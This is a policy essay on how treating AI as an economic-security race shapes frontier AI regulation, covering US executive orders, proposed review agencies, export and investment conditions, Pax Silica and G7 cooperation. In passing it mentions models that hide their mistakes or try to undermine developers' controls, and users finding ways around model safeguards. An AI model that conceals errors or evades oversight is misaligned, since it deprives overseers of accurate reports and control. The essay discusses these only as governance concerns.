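Critics also question whether China is in the race that Americans describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese sprint for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But if Americans act on that story, China may feel forced to race, which would make the story true.

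The argument that the economic security frame crowds out safety measures depends more on whether officials believe in an AI race than on whether they are right. Abiri's main evidence on this is the letters companies sent the White House in March 2025, when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to risks. Amazon said that open markets were best for national security.

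Abiri reads the letters as requests for relief from regulation in exchange for voluntary cooperation. This reading fits OpenAI and Google better than Anthropic, which supported the goal of American dominance but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model quickly. The letters are better evidence of what companies thought would persuade the White House than of what did persuade it. Trump had already revoked Biden's order and announced the goal of dominance, so the companies' use of the same language isn't surprising.

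Congress has been harder to persuade. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to beat China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Polling reported in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* found that about eight in ten Americans, including majorities of both parties, want more AI regulation. In securitization theory's terms, most of the audience has not accepted the claim that beating China requires such a ban.

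Opponents of new safety rules don't need to persuade the public. Companies can carry on as before unless a new law passes, so a president and a few legislators can block rules that most voters want. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation. The race argument therefore probably works better for blocking new safety rules than for removing existing ones.

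### Lower standards under the same name

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a US research group, argue that talk of a race can also lower the standard of safety while people keep using the word "safety". They focus on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone has to act. Engineers in dangerous industries often state these as numbers. For example, at the strictest of four standard levels, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

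Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in AI. Companies promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. They also use the engineering term "safety case" loosely. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so the companies' safety cases cannot show this. Khlaaf and Myers West say that governments accept such weak assurances because they believe in an arms race and want to adopt AI quickly. Their example is a US Defense Department task force that was meant to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use, but was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

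The paper is about military and safety-critical systems, so it shows little about rules for consumer chatbots. Khlaaf and Myers West also understand safety differently from many of the people who worry about crowding out. They regard warnings about extinction as speculative, and blame AI safety organisations as well as companies for the loose standards. The paper criticises some of the tests those organisations most want, such as tests of whether a model would try to undermine its developers' controls.

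The argument's own historical example also makes it less certain. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed methods for setting risk thresholds during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He suggested that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people. So a government can set strict standards during an arms race. However, Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, and the race was for weapons. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate with AI, because the armed forces and the public often use the same companies' models.

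### What American texts show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how American institutions talk about AI, using 25 documents and statements from government bodies, scientific and policy organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, some taken from securitization theory and others added after a first reading. The most common code was "security", with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Control" had 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

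They also counted how often two codes appeared together:

| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

"Risk" is between four and five times as common as "adversary" in the collection. "Security" appears with "risk" and "adversary" in roughly the same proportion, but "regulation" appears with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" only once. We would expect this if people thinking about an enemy rarely think about regulating AI, but it could also be that different institutions write about different subjects.

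Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find both threat-based and risk-based language in the government texts, and think that an institution's job largely explains which it uses. In a 2019 report, the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of the codes assigned to that report and "regulation" 3.34 per cent, compared with 1.60 and 20.32 per cent in Biden's 2023 executive order. Politics may matter too, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this inconclusive, and a 2020 Trump order on the government's own use of AI mostly avoided threat language.

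The study recommends risk management over threat language, on the grounds that risk management allows long-term rules and makes international agreement easier. A government can hardly negotiate safety standards with a country it describes as the danger. The study's eventual goal is for AI to become a matter of ordinary politics. Its counts do not test this advice, because it did not track what happened after each document.

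A sample like this can show which institutions use each language but not how common either one is, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government reports that discussed AI in terms of national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Long documents also add more to the totals than short ones. The latest texts they cite are from 2024, so the study does not cover Trump's second term. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, which used official texts from 2023 to 2025 and a different method, also found that "risk" was the central term in American policy. In those texts, the words most closely associated with "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", which suggests that officials were thinking about whether products work properly.

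### The retreat of 2025

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, a Lawfare article (Kraus, 2025), gives evidence from outside the United States. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code that asked developers to test for dangers such as models that copy themselves, but their 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". NATO published a plan to "win the technology adoption race" and accepted some extra risk in exchange for speed. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI, and the British government kept delaying its AI bill.

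Kraus names several causes besides competition with China, including lobbying, growing evidence that AI is useful, and pressure from the Trump administration. Some Republicans also suspect that "AI safety" is another name for left-wing social policy, a concern unrelated to economic security.

France is the clearest European example. In 2022 it proposed that the AI Act cover general-purpose models. Mistral, a French AI company with a former minister among its founders, then raised 105 million euros. By late 2023 France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". Wanting a national company to succeed was enough to change French officials' minds, without a military threat. The final AI Act still included rules for general-purpose models.

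American states also kept passing AI laws, including 18 in California, where many leading developers are based. This fits the view quite well, since state legislators are not responsible for keeping the country ahead of China. But states differ from Washington in other ways, such as which party is in power.

Kraus wrote in August 2025, ten months before the US government began to restrict access to its own companies' leading models. The article describes that year well, but the retreat did not continue unchanged.

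### Strict measures that survive

Governments that treat AI as an economic security issue may remove weak, general rules but leave strong, narrow ones in place. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty, which covered many developers but required them only to report information. The June 2026 order covered just two Anthropic models, but it led the company to withdraw them. The order was much stricter than the duty in how far the government was willing to restrict its own companies.

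Narrow measures can also protect people in other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that limits what AI models can do in biology because it fears an attack on its own territory, which would make other countries safer too. A government that makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies also makes it harder for criminals to steal them. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme partly to keep its adversaries from acquiring such weapons, and this reduced the danger for everyone.

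This is a good answer to the claim that the frame removes safety measures in general, but it is less convincing for dangers that no adversary causes. Officials can learn from a reporting duty about problems they had not thought of, such as a model that hides its mistakes, but a ban on foreign access tells them nothing about how a model behaves. Narrow measures may also disappear when officials change their minds about what helps the country, as Trump did when he allowed Nvidia to sell better chips to China. The frame therefore seems to crowd out mainly rules that protect the public without giving the country an advantage over anyone.

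### What would refute the view

The clearest counterexample to this argument would be a government that believes it is in a race but still puts a lasting legal duty on its frontier AI developers to prevent accidents as well as misuse by enemies. China comes close, because its leaders call AI a strategic technology yet require assessments before public release. But these assessments are partly a means of political control, and the government dropped a broader licensing requirement from its 2023 draft rules.

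Cooperation between rivals would also count against the view. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported such an agreement in September. If the two governments used the channel to exchange test results or warn each other about accidents, it would show that countries in a race can still adopt measures other than those against an adversary. So far the channel is only a promise, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump again rejected global regulation of AI in November.

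Researchers could also test the view on a larger sample, such as several hundred bills. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) offers a way to score AI policies separately on national security, which includes export controls, and on safety, which includes testing and incident reporting. Researchers could then check whether bills that score high on national security tend to score low on safety. They would also have to track which bills became law, since the frame could affect which bills pass without changing how they are drafted.

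Finally, the view would be much weaker if governments that rarely talk about security abandoned safety rules as often as those that stress it. Australia is one such government that dropped its planned guardrails. If many others did the same, the desire for investment and growth would be enough to explain why governments abandon safety rules.

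## The case that a security frame makes strict measures acceptable

The belief that AI will decide which country comes out ahead can also lead people to want strict rules. A model powerful enough to matter in a contest with China could also do great damage if a terrorist used it or its developer made a mistake. Governments already tightly control nuclear material and dangerous viruses for similar reasons. People who argue this way think legislators who would vote against "AI regulation" may well vote for "AI security", even if the two would require much the same of a company.

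The record of Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the US Senate's Commerce Committee, seems to support this case. In 2025 he wanted a "light" regulatory touch and introduced a bill that would let companies seek ten-year waivers from federal regulations (Roll Call, *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, 2025). By September 2026 he was working with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). That month Senate negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws, which companies had long wanted, so it offered more than security.

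The White House changed course too. President Trump had called Biden's requirement that developers share test results one of the previous administration's "radical practices". Sixteen months later, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that Trump's officials were considering an "arguably more intrusive" measure, a review of models before release with a role for the National Security Agency (NSA).

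Security language has failed before, though. In 2024 four senators from both parties, including Mitt Romney, proposed federal oversight of frontier models, limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, stressed that American industry should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries. Congress did not enact the proposal. By contrast, senators in September 2026 had just seen a summer of incidents with AI agents, which may have persuaded them more than security language did.

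### What security agencies have that regulators lack

A consumer regulator usually acts after a product has harmed someone and often has to go to court, while the Commerce Department can restrict a model with a letter. Security agencies also have staff with clearances, and some dangers are hard to test for without secret knowledge. For example, a tester has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone do it, and governments keep much of that knowledge classified.

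Intelligence agencies can also find out how close foreign rivals are to catching up. *After Mythos*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that China's AI industry is seven to eight months behind the American frontier and recommends that spy agencies track the gap. Officials need this information to judge whether a restriction is worthwhile, since withholding a dangerous ability does less good if a foreign model will soon offer it. The paper also recommends that the NSA help AI developers detect intruders, as it already does for other companies.

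The security officials now in charge of AI are addressing more than foreign threats. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the White House task force on superintelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

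### A statutory review agency

Martijn Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological competition with China. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a new federal agency with power to restrict American models, and argues for it largely on competitive grounds. The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off customers around the world for 18 days, and Rasser expects surprises like that to push foreign customers towards cheaper Chinese models. Companies can plan for a scheduled review, and a certificate from a rigorous agency might help them sell abroad.

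Developers would submit frontier models for a 30-day review before release, largely at the same time as their own testing. The agency would have outside experts check the results and would then publish written findings. Emergencies would follow a faster procedure. For example, if a rival company reported that it had found a way around a model's safeguards, the agency would have 72 hours to check that one claim against the test results it already held. If the check supported the claim, the agency could issue a temporary order. Independent testers would then repeat the work, and the order would lapse unless the agency explained its decision in writing within 30 days. Courts could review the result.

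Rasser wants the restriction to match the danger:

| What the reviewers find | What the agency could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who want to misuse the model | Conditional release, narrower access, more detailed logs |
| A dangerous ability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
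| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and involvement of other agencies |

Critics expect industry to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is worse, because the June order followed a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, and officials published no findings. The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms under conflict-of-interest rules. Several accredited testers would compete. Congress would fund the agency directly rather than through industry fees, and would have to renew its mandate periodically.

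The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the existing testing body, would supply the technical staff, but it has only about 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser points to proposals for $100 million a year.

The plan's weak point is the 72-hour review, which works only if the agency already knows the model well. It would do little about Chinese models that anyone can download or models that a company runs only internally. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Axios that testing just before release "could easily turn out to be rushed" because companies will press for speed. She suggested assessing the most capable models inside each company about every three months instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). That would also cover models that staff could misuse or spies could steal before release.

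Rasser wants allies to join through mutual recognition, in which each government accepts the others' test results instead of repeating the tests. This would start with the international network of AI testing bodies, which has ten member governments and could add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Members would next agree on common test standards and, much later, align their export controls. Rasser concedes that many allies see American export controls as a weapon and are trying to depend less on the United States. Since most leading models are American, allies would mostly accept American results and have few of their own to offer in return.

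### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would treat AI as the United States already treats nuclear material, pathogens and weapons. The government would sort models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each. American laboratories already use such levels for microbes. Biosafety level 1 covers microbes that rarely make anyone ill, while level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, requires sealed facilities and usually full-body protective suits. Federal technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the AI levels together, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

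This would answer Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that AI companies write vague thresholds for themselves. But a nuclear site's hazard category depends mainly on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Nobody can measure a model's danger so directly, and testers may miss an ability that a user later draws out. Six months seems a very short time to solve that problem.

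Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, much as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do in their industries. They would have full access to buildings and models and would check safeguards during a model's development, which partly addresses Toner's concern. The proposal limits them to national security and keeps them out of business decisions and content moderation. The limit on content moderation may reassure Republicans who distrust talk of AI safety.

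The liability rules cover only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could face civil penalties if they knowingly hid dangers, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented their systems. A security argument can therefore produce very strict rules for military AI without helping people harmed by civilian chatbots.

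RAND, a research organisation, studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards. It found that the overseers of these industries had not trusted markets to produce adequate safeguards. Even some people who usually prefer markets now have the same doubt about AI.

### The power to block a release

Dario Amodei asked for government power over Anthropic and its competitors two days before the June order. His essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI systems that automate AI research, and the government could "block or deter deployment" if they found unacceptable risks. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic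 AI deployments* reports that Amodei wanted to limit the power to those four areas and add protections against political favouritism.

Amodei's model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft type before airlines can fly it. Anthropic had previously supported state laws that required companies to be more open about risks. Amodei now thought those laws were not enough, and cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

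Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. But Washington moved quickly, and in July a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). By early December three more bills would have let the government block models, according to Hashim and colleagues, though only one of the three had a Republican sponsor and none had become law.

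The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* calls the rule an attempt to crush competitors, and compares it to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. The criticism is partly fair. A small company would find mandatory tests harder to afford than Anthropic would, and a developer that publishes its weights can't recall a model after release, so it has more to fear from a refusal. Applying the rule only to the most capable models would protect most small firms, but would do little for an open-weight developer near the frontier.

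### Safety conditions on licences, purchases and investments

Governments could also attach safety conditions to the economic security tools they already have, such as export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. A licence could forbid the buyer from hosting the training of a very large model unless the model's developer had shown test results.

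Procurement is simpler, because a government can refuse to buy a model that fails a test. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal AI rules would use purchasing this way, but Khan (2026) objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the test methods it relies on do not yet exist. The White House has already used purchasing to influence how models behave. It gave agencies until March 2026 to make sure the AI they used was "truthful", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The aim was to remove political bias, not to limit dangerous abilities.

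Investment approval could reach companies that sell nothing to the government. Suppose that in 2028 a Gulf investment fund wants 30 per cent of a French developer whose newest model carries systemic risk under the AI Act. Under the EU's new screening regulation, France will have to review the purchase and may attach conditions. It could approve the deal on these terms:

- Before the deal closes, government testers get six weeks with the model. They try to steal its weights and check whether it gives serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
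- The developer fixes what they find, and they test again.
- The developer submits each later model above the threshold for the same tests while the fund holds its stake, and reports serious incidents.
- If the developer or the fund breaks the terms, the authority can impose a fine or make the fund sell.

The French authority would have to connect each condition to a danger that the investment creates. A foreign owner could make theft of the weights more likely, so a test of how well they are protected is easy to justify. An accident is just as likely with a French owner, so the company could challenge a condition aimed only at accidents. A developer that raised all its money in France would face no conditions. For a data centre, the authority could more easily demand guards, and records of which customers train large models, since the operator usually can't see what those models do.

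No government seems to have made safety testing of a model a condition of approving an investment, though authorities often keep their conditions confidential, so there may be unpublished cases. The American screening committee does enforce conditions on other subjects. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, a phone company with a German parent, for failing to protect sensitive data as it had promised. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42 in 2024 came closer to including a safety condition. The two companies signed a binding agreement on secure and responsible AI after consulting their governments, but it was a contract between the companies. Australia's planned conditions on data centres do not cover model safety.

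### Secrecy and arbitrary use

Security powers usually come with secrecy and wide discretion. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The White House shared an outline of the process with a few companies but did not publish it. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that civil society groups demanded the details and that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to get them. Outsiders who do not know the test cannot tell whether officials apply it fairly. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the administration has gutted agencies and is susceptible to outside interests, so the public has little reason to trust its judgment.

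Those who favour security powers reply that Congress can write limits into law. In an August 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators told the administration that reviewing frontier models ultimately "requires a statutory framework" and that the framework should be public. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) shows how much a law can settle in advance. The act provides for licensed outside verifiers, specifies which incidents companies must report, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could also enforce it, so a president who lost interest or wanted to protect a favoured company could not simply let enforcement lapse.

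Some secrecy is also compatible with outside checks. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps to set the classified standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. The centres' staff have clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on AI companies for money. Officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the government's standards institute to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner". These changes would make errors and favouritism easier to catch, but the public still could not see the test.

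A statute does not necessarily make a security system more open. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment someone produces it, as a precedent for classifying AI research. They also warn that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow this, so they could strike down part of even a carefully written law.

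The reply also depends on a president agreeing to the limits. An administration that believes it can already stop a model with a letter has little to gain from a law requiring it to publish its reasons and meet deadlines. The companies would gain more because they would know what the government could do to them. That may be part of why Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for federal rules in June 2026.

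## The case that the frame limits cooperation to trusted partners

A government with strict rules and its own testers still has to decide which foreigners may see the test results and use the models. On the third view, the economic security frame mainly affects this decision, and governments continue to cooperate on safety with the countries they trust.

Military alliances also sort countries, but their members usually welcome each other's strength. If one NATO member learns how to stop a new missile, the others are safer. In economic security, an ally is also a competitor and a customer. Suppose British testers find that a leading American model leaks its users' data. British banks that use the model need to know at once, but a French developer could use the finding to win those banks as customers. Washington therefore has a reason to keep the finding quiet, even among allies. The British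 government, meanwhile, worries that banks that can't work without the model depend on a foreign company and on the government that can give that company orders.

### How dependence becomes power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence". They pointed out that many global networks are lopsided, although people often assume that trade makes countries depend on each other about equally. New users gain most by joining where everyone else already is, so most connections end up running through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

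Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. In 2018 the United States pressed SWIFT to do so again, and it suspended some Iranian banks although European governments objected. A chokepoint can therefore be used against an ally's policy as well as an enemy's economy.

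To make much use of a hub, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders, and the United States has both for AI. Most foreign users reach American models over the internet, so the developer or cloud provider can cut them off, as Anthropic did on government orders in June 2026. Providers can also monitor their users. *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang 2026) cites reports that Anthropic experimented with identifying users of its coding assistant who were based in China. A country can partly protect itself by running a model on its own computers, but it needs new permission for each new version.

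### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the US State Department's main group of chosen partners, works on the supply chains behind AI. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) commits its signatories to cooperate on everything from minerals and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models". They aim to reduce "excessive dependencies", work together on investment security and protect sensitive technology. They also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. "Trusted partners" has a looser meaning here than in the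 rules for restricted models, since a Pax Silica partner need only be a reliable supplier or customer and need not have passed any security check.

Model safety is almost absent from the declaration. The signatories call "trustworthy systems" essential to their security and prosperity, but they do not mention testing models, reporting incidents or limiting dangerous abilities. At a second summit in June 2026, 35 governments signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It commits them to a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and again includes no safety measures. This fits the first view (that the frame crowds safety out) better than the third.

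However, we shouldn't infer too much from what a supply-chain agreement leaves out. Six of the seven founders also belong to the international network of government AI testing bodies, so they may do their safety work there. The overlap is some evidence that governments choose similar partners for trade and for testing.

The choice of members also shows that trust can change quickly. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had put Canada in its most trusted tier and Israel and Singapore in the middle one. Under President Trump, Israel and Singapore became founding members of Pax Silica, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the exclusion of Canada and Mexico among the criticisms of the group after its second summit. Canada has its own AI safety institute, so doing safety work is evidently not enough for membership. Bean also lists complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused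 and too centred on the United States. Bean still considers it the best available forum for keeping the American lead, but found few tangible results.

In November 2026 a smaller group within Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed, although the Commission had joined Pax Silica in June. The declaration provides for five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). If the working groups start to exchange reports of stolen model weights, that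 will be useful for safety, but only for ten governments.

### The G7

The G7 has handled economic security and AI safety side by side since 2023. At that year's summit in Hiroshima, its leaders issued a statement on economic security that condemned economic coercion, and began the talks that led to a voluntary code for AI developers.

The leaders combined the two subjects again at Evian, France, in June 2026. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they promise to look for weak points in critical technologies, reduce dependence and address "the risk of technology leakage". They also ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information, "as appropriate", because of recent developments in frontier models. The group works on threats to the financial system, so the request covers only part of what frontier models might do. Bitter (2026),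 in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes a broader commitment from the same summit to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models.

The summit opened three days after the US order against Anthropic. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reported that leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions, mostly to strengthen their cyber defences. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that access was in the "mutual interest" of both sides because their financial systems are connected (The National, 2026). This is good evidence for the third view, since the governments responded to a security restriction by discussing who should be exempt. But a partner allowed to use a model may not be allowed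 to examine it, and a bank that uses an American model to search its own software for flaws learns little about whether the model is safe.

### What governments could share with rivals

Some kinds of safety research are much riskier to share than others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider three risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software. They split the first risk in two, because a government may worry that models everywhere will improve or that its rival will catch up. Some safety techniques do make models more capable. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, for instance, makes it both better behaved and more useful.

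They then apply these risks to four areas of research. They judge the first two in the table to be easier to share than the last two:

| Area | Example | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | It checks a claim that somebody has already made, so it need not reveal much or improve any model. Inspectors might still learn how a data centre protects itself. |
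| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | It records what both sides already know, and neither needs access to the other's systems. Governments may push for standards that favour their own companies. |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | The same computers can train dangerous models, and a partner could tamper with them. |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testers learn how to draw out a model's strongest abilities, may have to reveal national secrets and may need close access to the model. |

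Verification has a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, so each side could check what it needed to and not much more. Rivals have also shared safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how its locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons worked. The basic design was simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war.

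Bucknall and colleagues do not advise governments to avoid the two harder areas. For example, rivals could safely compare tests for false or biased answers, or work on making tests more reliable. The researchers did not weigh the benefits of cooperation, and they ranked the areas by reasoning about each one, not from a record of what went wrong when countries cooperated.

The ranking gives governments a reason to test for dangerous abilities only with trusted partners, but little reason to exclude China from talks on a common definition of an incident or on general standards for protecting model weights. If they exclude China from those talks too, the technical risks can't explain it, and the economic security frame becomes a more likely cause.

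Academics have been less selective than governments in choosing partners. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety. These figures stop before 2023, when the United States had only just begun to restrict chip exports, so researchers may have become more cautious since.

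### Managed dependence

A country without a frontier AI developer has to work out how to become and remain a trusted partner. Merchant (2026) proposes a strategy for Australia in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, and argues that the country can't build its way out of dependence. By one estimate, developing frontier AI would cost about US$500 billion, while the most detailed Australian proposal would spend up to A$5 billion. Data centres in Australia don't end the dependence either, because most belong to American companies and all need American chips.

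Merchant therefore advises the government to accept dependence and bargain over its terms. Australia would ask for models as capable as those Americans can use, and for enough reliable computing power inside Australia to run them for sensitive work. It would negotiate at three levels:

- With the US government, it would seek a technology agreement that exempts Australia from export controls on frontier models. The United States already lets Australia trade in many defence goods without a licence under AUKUS, the defence pact between the two countries and Britain.
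- With developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, it would seek promises of timely access to new models and fair prices for Australian customers.
- With cloud companies, it would trade land, energy and planning approval for guaranteed capacity.

Merchant wants to avoid the terms of the British technology agreement. That agreement depended on unrelated trade talks, so the United States could suspend it as punishment.

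Australia's bargaining power would come from being useful. Merchant calls this "cooperative leverage" and argues that a close ally can't credibly threaten to withhold what it offers, because its value lies in being reliable. The most useful assets are those the AI supply chain needs and the United States can't easily replace. One candidate is gallium, a metal used in chips, because China produces 98 per cent of it. Another is land and power for data centres where American companies could train their models.

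Merchant's plan for testing, the third asset, could narrow Australia's safety work. Australia's AI Safety Institute has about A$7.5 million a year, against A$132 million for its British counterpart. Merchant would limit it to national security evaluations, because a broad mandate "replicates functions the United States can source elsewhere". That limit makes sense if the institute's purpose is to win access. But Australians also need to know about ordinary malfunctions in the models they import, and testing for those would earn little favour in Washington.

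The June order is a problem for the strategy. Australia already had the trust that Merchant describes, through AUKUS and the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, but the order still covered Australians along with every other foreign national. Merchant replies that formal agreements would make the next restriction more embarrassing for the American government, because it would be cutting off a partner it had publicly praised. This may be true of a dispute that builds up slowly, but officials imposed the June order so suddenly that they don't seem to have given much weight to embarrassment in front of allies.

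### A place in production networks

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, disputes the idea that middle powers should understand their economic security through the contest between the United States and China. It argues that the leading AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, which people wrongly project onto the companies' countries. For other countries, the arms race metaphor makes AI policy look like a choice of sides.

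The Bennett School's alternative starts from the fact that components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods. Even a country with its own AI models needs foreign chips, cables and power equipment, and some components have only a few makers. The Bennett School therefore argues that a government should find out exactly where it depends on others, reduce the worst dependencies and strengthen what others need from it. It recommends public purchasing, firm competition policy and support for open-source models. Its example of a good strategy is Vietnam, which backs a national technology company and research on models for its own language while keeping partnerships abroad.

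Britain's strategy is less consistent. Its government chose AI as an industry in which British companies should grow, but also signalled that it would go easier on the dominant technology companies.

On this account a government needs several partners rather than one protector. That could help safety, because a country with only one supplier may have to accept a model that fails its tests. The Bennett School is writing about growth, though, and does not weigh the safety risks of open-source models, which nobody can recall after release.

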